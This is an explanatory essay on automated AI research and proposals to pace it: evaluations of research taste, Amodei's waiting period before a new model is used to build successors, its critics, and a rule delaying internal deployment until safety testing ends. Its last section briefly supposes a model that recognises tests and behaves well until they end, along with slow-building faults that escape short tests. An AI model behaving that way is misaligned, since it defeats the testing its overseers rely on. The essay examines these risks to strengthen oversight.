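Models are much better at judging experiments in ordinary AI research, at least when someone gives them the problem. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models designed a series of experiments on eight research tasks while a separate agent wrote the code. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human expert with less than half the computing power (a factor of 2.3, with a likely range of 1.15 to 4.4). Among the leading models, this factor has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores have risen more steadily, so the apparent acceleration depends partly on the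 measure.

How well AI does at research seems to depend more on whether a result comes with a reliable score than on whether the research is about capabilities or safety. Chen and colleagues' agents did well on safety, and the models in InnovationEval did badly at inventing a new training method, so TASTE and TasteVal don't show that AI is simply good at capability research and bad at safety research. The worry is that reliable scores are less common in safety research.

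Suppose, hypothetically, that AI does every measurable task ten times as fast as people, who still do the rest. If nine tenths of capability research is measurable, it speeds up by a factor of 1/(0.9/10 + 0.1), or about 5.3. If only half of safety research is measurable, the factor is 1/(0.5/10 + 0.5), or about 1.8. Progress would then speed up almost three times as much as error correction, even though AI does the measurable tasks equally fast in both.

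A company can offset some of this by giving safety research more of its people and computers. frmsaul recommends building more good tests for safety work, which would let AI do a larger share of it. Both take time to put in place.

### Proposals to set the pace

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter that asks the US government to support an international effort on ways to control the speed of automated AI development. The signatories include Anthropic's chief science officer Jared Kaplan, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Amodei. They wrote that society may need the option to buy time and that no company or country wants to slow down alone, but they did not call for an immediate halt.

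Any such arrangement needs a way to check that everyone is keeping to it. Davidson pointed out in 2023 that this is harder for software than for chips. Companies know roughly how many chips their rivals are buying, but cannot see when a rival has found a better algorithm. The methods Amodei proposed in September included placing outside evaluators inside every leading company.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) added a speed limit to a list of principles for legislation. A company that had trained a much more capable model would have to wait before using it to improve future models. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could extend it. Amodei calls this "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop", after the rods that slow the reaction in a nuclear reactor. Anthropic will start with a 14-day wait.

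In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström considers the 14-day wait absurdly short. If humans lose control of AI after six more generations, and no progress takes place during each wait, the policy delays that loss by 6 × 14 = 84 days. Häggström thinks that a company which might destroy the world should stop whether or not its rivals do.

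Even 84 days may be an overestimate, because a company can continue its research with the previous model during the wait. If the new model would make research 20% faster, 60 days of work with the old one achieves as much as 50 days with the new one, so the wait delays research by only ten days. If the new model would double the speed of research, the delay is 30 days. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) added this effect to a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days.

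Gould and Bostock conclude that this rule would not gain the year or two that Amodei had hoped for from pacing. Their figures depend on the forecasting model, but their reasoning is sound as long as successive AI models are similar. The same reasoning also partly supports the rule, because it would slow a company only a little when a new model is slightly better, and much more when the model is a large leap forward, which is when extra time would be most useful. A stricter version, which the AI Futures Project has discussed, would allow AI research only with models trained at least nine months earlier.

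Other critics care more about who sets the limit than about its length. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Anthropic was ahead and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei first proposed slowing the race. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Anthropic's own racing encourages others to race, and considers even its safety standards badly inadequate.

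People who want AI sooner have objections too, and Amodei shares some of them. He rejects a complete pause because he thinks authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, and because people would lose its benefits. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Opponents have also accused Anthropic of seeking rules that would protect it from competitors. A waiting period somewhat supports that suspicion, since a company that is ahead would find one easier to bear than a company trying to catch up. But it would also slow the leader's use of its best model and let others narrow the gap.

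These pressures probably explain why Anthropic's wait is much shorter than the one Amodei recommends for everyone. The Straits Times cites investors and the need to keep up with rivals. Amodei has said the company may lengthen its wait over time.

### What a wait could reveal

Testing for a failure rate of one in 10,000 requires 30,000 tasks, which 1,000 copies of a model can complete in 30 hours if each does one task an hour. A 14-day wait could therefore reveal even quite rare faults, provided that the faults appear within an hour and somebody has designed a test that detects them.

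Running more copies doesn't help with a fault that takes two months of continuous work to develop. An agent's stored memories might slowly change what it does, or many agents working together might develop habits that none of them shows alone. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) expects such problems to become more common as models improve, so she proposes lengthening the wait over time, from ten days to perhaps 90. In the example at the start of this section, where a flaw takes two months to cause noticeable trouble, a 14-day wait would probably miss it, while a 90-day wait would leave a month to repair it.

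Her rule is broader than Amodei's because it would bar the company from using the new model internally for anything except safety testing. Developers would regularly send an outside auditor a short code computed from the model's exact weights, and the wait for each version would begin when its code arrived. She would let developers keep training during the wait, partly because blocking it would cause new algorithms to pile up and give companies a reason to submit fewer versions for testing. The auditor could allow early use in an emergency, such as an attack by another AI that only the new model could stop.

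Amodei's version forbids only research meant to make future models more capable, so the newest model could do safety research during the wait. It could look for faults in its predecessor or help design the tests it will have to pass itself. Error correction would then get a short head start in every generation. But a training method that makes a model more reliable may also make it more capable, and a company would often have to decide for itself which purpose a project served.

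Waiting longer will not by itself expose a model that recognises tests and behaves well until they are over. Researchers might still detect such a model by examining its internal workings. This takes time, so a longer wait could help indirectly, though it would help less if the methods for doing this did not yet exist.

The results also have to be able to change what happens next. Under a purely fixed wait, a company that finds a serious flaw on day 13 could still start using the model on day 15. annawang mentions that the wait could instead end only when the model meets some condition, and Amodei would let an agency extend it. Anthropic has said it will delay its next training run beyond January if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety, but it will judge that progress itself.
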